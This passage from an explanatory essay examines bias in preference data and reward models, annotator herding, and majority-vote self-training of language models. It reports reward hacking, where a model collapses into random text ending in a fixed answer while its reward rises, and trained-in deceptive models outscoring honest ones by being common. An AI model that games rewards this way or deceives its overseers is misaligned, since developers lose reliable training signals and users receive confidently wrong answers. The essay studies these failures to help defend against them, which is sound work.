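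However, the features need to be interpreted separately. The reward models strongly preferred lists, but so did the people in the experiment, so the lists in the training data may reflect a sincere preference. Jargon is better evidence of amplification. Annotators had favoured it only slightly in the training data, yet the models' choices differed from those of most people on more than half of the jargon comparisons. The comparison with people is rough because it uses 100 pairs for each feature.

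Newer reward models have some of the same faults and some opposite ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. When they added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at telling correct answers from wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. Given two wrong answers, all five gave the higher score to the one that sounded certain. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

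These tests measure the finished reward models, so they can't show how much of the bias came from annotators. *BA-DPO* (2026) assumes that the labels themselves are biased and proposes a correction for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The comparisons that developers use to test reward models can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes software that searches a dataset for simple features that predict its labels. In one part of the benchmark RewardBench2, most of the signal came from the length and formatting of the rejected replies, and only one of the ten strongest predictors was a particular word. A reward model could therefore score well there without judging the content. In another part of the benchmark, none of 95 candidate features predicted the labels.

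Testing on items where the cue is misleading, as with the long bad essays and short good ones, also works for reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) searched a large collection of human votes on chatbot replies for pairs in which people preferred the shorter reply, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The test still relies on the voters' judgement, but they can't have chosen these replies for being longer.

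### Removing one cue can strengthen another

A developer can try to correct a reward model's preference for long replies by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training a small language model. Their strongest penalty shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started.

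A likely explanation is that shorter replies leave less room to express doubt, and the reward model already gave confident answers higher scores. The developer would then have replaced one cue, length, with another, confidence, which may be more harmful because overconfident mistakes are harder for users to notice than padding.

The usual tests would not reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that shifted it elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply in the set. The chatbot writes different replies after training, and the new bias may appear only in those. They reviewed 30 published studies of bias corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

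They recommend examining what the chatbot writes after training and tracking at least its length, confidence and sycophancy. This can catch a shift from one of these features to another, but not to one that nobody is measuring.

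## How exposed is the human feedback used to train language models?

Annotators who compare chatbot replies have a reason to herd only if they gain by matching someone else's answers. AI developers have checked annotators' answers against those of in-house researchers and those of other annotators, and the two checks create different incentives.

### Matching the researchers

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reviews how developers have run reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on people's judgements of its replies. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI compared the answers of applicants for the labelling work with those of its researchers and set a "soft" cutoff at 75% agreement. The researchers also scored sample replies that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. Once the work began, the researchers answered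 labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Coyne calls this approach "extension", because the annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. An annotator who guesses what the researchers would say is therefore doing the job as intended. The researchers' answers work like gold questions, so annotators can't pass by all relying on a cue that the researchers don't use. But if the researchers favour longer replies, the annotators they hire will too.

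A cutoff of this kind also selects people with similar tastes. Suppose the test has 50 comparisons and the pass mark is 38. Of two equally careful applicants, one who agrees with the researchers 80% of the time has an 81% chance of passing, and one who agrees 70% of the time has a 22% chance. Because the test comes before hiring, it gives workers no reason to stay careful afterwards.

In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers chose crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the chatbot, according to Coyne. They let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, although they banned a few who produced very poor data. They also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which Coyne thinks made the workers' judgements less independent.

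Both accounts describe past practice. They show that a developer can collect preference data without rewarding annotators for matching each other, but they don't show what either company does today.

### Matching other annotators

In September 2025, the Guardian reported on people who rated the output of Google's AI products. Two raters whose scores for the same item differed had to hold "consensus meetings" to resolve the difference. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater pressured the other into changing their answer. Google told the newspaper that the ratings do not directly affect its models.

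Google hires such raters through contractors. The Nation (2025) reports that one contractor, GlobalLogic, assigned people to projects including Gemini, Google's AI assistant. It also cites an estimate by someone who works with the raters that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

Giving in to a forceful colleague isn't herding in the sense used here, because the two raters talk to each other. But if meetings to settle disagreements take time and are unpleasant, a rater has a reason to predict the other's score in advance, even without a bonus for matching, and that can lead to herding. In the earlier example with 10% abusive comments, a rater who answered "harmless" to 100 comments that looked abusive would have 24 fewer meetings with an honest colleague than one who reported the abuse.

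The Guardian's account of pressure comes from one worker, so it can't show how common the problem was. Google's statement limits the possible damage but doesn't rule it out, because ratings used only to measure performance can still influence which version of a model a company keeps.

Human judgement is still a large part of training language models. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several were fired for using AI to do the work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve the models.

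It is much less clear how many of these workers depend on agreement for their pay or their next assignment. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, calls the supply chain for this work highly opaque and describes non-disclosure agreements that make workers afraid to speak about their conditions.

The report's survey of 160 data workers in the United States suggests that many would be tempted by shortcuts. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. The survey's organisers campaign for these workers, and the respondents may not be typical. A worker with little time and unclear instructions has more reason to rely on an obvious cue,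 but the survey doesn't show that anyone did so to match other workers' answers.

### What discussion can correct

Annotators have good reason to discuss their disagreements. One of them may have missed a sentence in a reply, or know something the other doesn't. A translator who knows what *embarazada* means, for example, can explain it to the others. Discussion can also reveal that two people are reading the guidelines differently, which the company can then correct for everybody.

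Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 80% of the time. They are both right on 64% of items and disagree on 32%. If discussion settles a disagreement correctly with probability *d*, the agreed labels are right with probability 0.64 + 0.32*d*:

| How often discussion reaches the right answer | Accuracy of agreed labels |
|---|---|
| 30% | 74% |
| 50% | 80% |
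| 80% | 90% |
| 100% | 96% |

If the more forceful rater always wins and is no more likely to be right, *d* is 50%, and the meetings make the labels no more accurate than a single rater's. If the better-informed rater usually persuades the other, the meetings improve accuracy more than a third independent opinion would. The final labels show perfect agreement in every case, so the company can't use the agreement rate to tell which of these is happening.

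The company can find out by recording each rater's first answer and having an expert check a sample of the disputed items. Keeping the first answers also preserves two independent judgements, which would be lost if the company stored only the agreed label. The meetings are less likely to encourage herding if the company pays raters for the time and doesn't count disagreements against them.

### When there may be no right answer

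Correcting annotators' answers makes sense only when those answers can be wrong. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is a reasonable check when they apply a company's policy or judge a fact, such as whether a reply gives the correct date. It is unsuitable when the developer wants to know what a population prefers, or wants a representative group to decide how the chatbot should behave, because real disagreement is then part of the answer.

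Instructions to annotators often leave the purpose of their work unclear. OpenAI asked the InstructGPT annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that they could have taken this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinions. Annotators who don't know which standard to use, but know that someone will compare their answers with their colleagues' answers, could reasonably guess what their colleagues will say.

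Suppose 60% of people prefer a warm, vague reply and 40% prefer a blunt, precise one. Honest answers would lead a reward model to score the warm reply about 0.4 higher. If annotators can tell which reply is more popular, those who prefer the blunt reply do better under output agreement by choosing the warm one. If nine in ten of them did so, the split would become 96 to 4 and the gap in scores would grow to 3.2. The developer would then train the chatbot as though almost everyone preferred the warm reply.

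Raters can herd only when they can predict the popular answer. A rater who has no idea which reply others prefer can treat their own preference as evidence of what other people like, so answering honestly is their best way to match the others. The most exposed comparisons are therefore those in which one reply has an obvious popular appeal, such as politeness or a confident tone.

Some answers don't reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once in PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies. On three occasions, one annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help.

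The researchers classified 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% to people having no real view, as with the greeting. Another 32% seemed to involve opinions formed on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" was balanced or evasive. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, not preference data in general.

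Ratings also varied with the wording of a request. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings of pairs of requests that meant the same thing. In 17% of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

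The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, which helps explain why removing the most inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation for the results, because the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation, so a company couldn't easily screen out inconsistent annotators when hiring.

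The study compared people with themselves and didn't test the effect of paying them to match, so these findings aren't evidence of herding. They do suggest that the honest habits described earlier would offer less protection here, because an annotator with no view can choose the reply that others will probably choose without misreporting a preference.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators wouldn't remove herding either, because annotators who follow a cue give consistent answers. In a project with both careless and herding annotators, this filter could increase the herders' share of the labels.

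### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers also apply the incentive to match directly to models. For problems without an answer key, they can have a model answer each one many times and reward the most common answer, which is output agreement among attempts by the same model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model writes 32 solutions to a mathematics problem. Software takes the most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to each solution that reached it and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the process repeats with new solutions.

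It can work because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. Suppose the model gives its favourite answer to each problem 50% of the time and its second favourite 30% of the time. The favourite is right on 70% of problems and the second favourite on the rest. If the vote always picks the favourite, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5, the results are:

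| Rounds of training | Favourite answer | Second favourite | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 44% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% | 64% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | 69% |

Accuracy rises quickly towards 70% and can't go beyond it. On the other 30% of problems, the model gives the right answer fairly often at first but almost never does later. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers.

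*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer was wrong much more often on harder problems, where help is most needed. In an experiment on competition mathematics, *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement between a model's answers rose much faster with majority voting than with rewards based on correct answers, but accuracy did not improve to match.

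The rewards can look accurate while this happens. Suppose 20% of attempts give the same wrong answer, 10% give the right one, and the other 70% are scattered over many wrong answers. The vote picks the most common wrong answer, so training reinforces only that answer. Yet 70% of the rewards are correct, because the scattered answers are wrong and receive no reward. *TRUER* (2026) calls this a "lucky hit" effect.

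### Collapse onto one answer

A model's favourite answer can be wrong and still depend on the problem. But Shafayat and colleagues observed that a model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem, which is the uninformative equilibrium of output agreement.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on others. At its best, training with majority voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each training set. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as training with the correct answers. With the third, a collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while training with the correct answers kept improving the model. Accuracy also collapsed with one of the other sets when training went on for longer.

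The reward suddenly rose as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by a standard final answer that hardly depended on the problem. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority voting with Qwen and Llama models. Only the models with extra mathematical training improved. A more general model, Qwen2.5-3B, made temporary gains on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

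These experiments are strong evidence that rewarding agreement can produce uninformative answers, but weaker evidence about people. The 32 attempts come from a single model, so training changes them all together. Human annotators each have to arrive at a shared answer separately, and some would rather answer honestly.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to see when accuracy peaks. These problems are a form of gold question, and the method works even though the model never trains on their answers. Rahman and colleagues found that a small Llama model gained from majority voting if it had first learned from worked solutions that included the full reasoning, but not if it had seen only the final solutions. Further training on mathematical text increased the gains.

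Subtracting chance agreement, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule does, should also reduce the incentive for this collapse. The software could reward an answer for matching the majority on its own problem and penalise it for matching the majority on a different one. Giving the same answer to every problem would then earn 1 − 1 = 0. But the subtraction wouldn't correct a wrong majority answer specific to one problem.

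*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. But it concludes that such methods still tie the reward to the model's own answers, and that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". *TRUER* similarly notes that a wrong consensus can spread to a separate verifier trained on the majority answers.

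### Peer prediction as a reward for models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace the majority vote with a rule from peer prediction. Several models answer a question, and a separate model called the "expert" estimates how likely one model's answer is, both with and without seeing another's. If *A*<sub>*s*</sub> is the answer being scored and *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the answer the expert has to predict, the score is

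log *P*(*A*<sub>*t*</sub> | *A*<sub>*s*</sub>) − log *P*(*A*<sub>*t*</sub>).

If seeing the first answer raises the probability the expert gives the second from 20% to 40%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If every model gives the same standard answer to everything, an expert who knows this can predict the second answer perfectly without seeing the first, so the score is zero. The answers don't have to be identical, so the rule is suitable for long written reasoning.

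Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. When beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the groups of models and experts are large and varied enough.

To test the rule in training, the researchers made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer-prediction scores to build 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers and trained the model to prefer the better ones. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the scoring never used the correct answers. Training on the pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly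 worked less well.

Smaller experts were often better at detecting deception. When two copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered, one honestly and one deceptively, an expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 79% of questions. An expert with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44%. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is because a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one depends on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

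The method worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with less accurate answers. Preference judgements about tone or harmfulness are probably more like the humanities than mathematics.

Deceptive answers could also outscore honest ones by being common. In a test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored lower than honest ones when they were a minority, but higher when they made up half the group or more. A much smaller expert gave better results, though they were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

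The theorems also leave out shared cues, because each model has only one private answer to report or distort. On average, the score equals the mutual information between two models' answers. For yes-or-no questions with equally common answers, two honest models that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 0.10 bits. Two models that both follow an irrelevant feature of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words, would score 1 bit, so the rule would reward them more for following the cue, as it would human workers.

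The models had little opportunity to learn such a cue in the experiment because they trained on a fixed set of pairs, rather than repeatedly generating new answers and receiving scores for them. Majority-vote training collapsed under that kind of repeated feedback.
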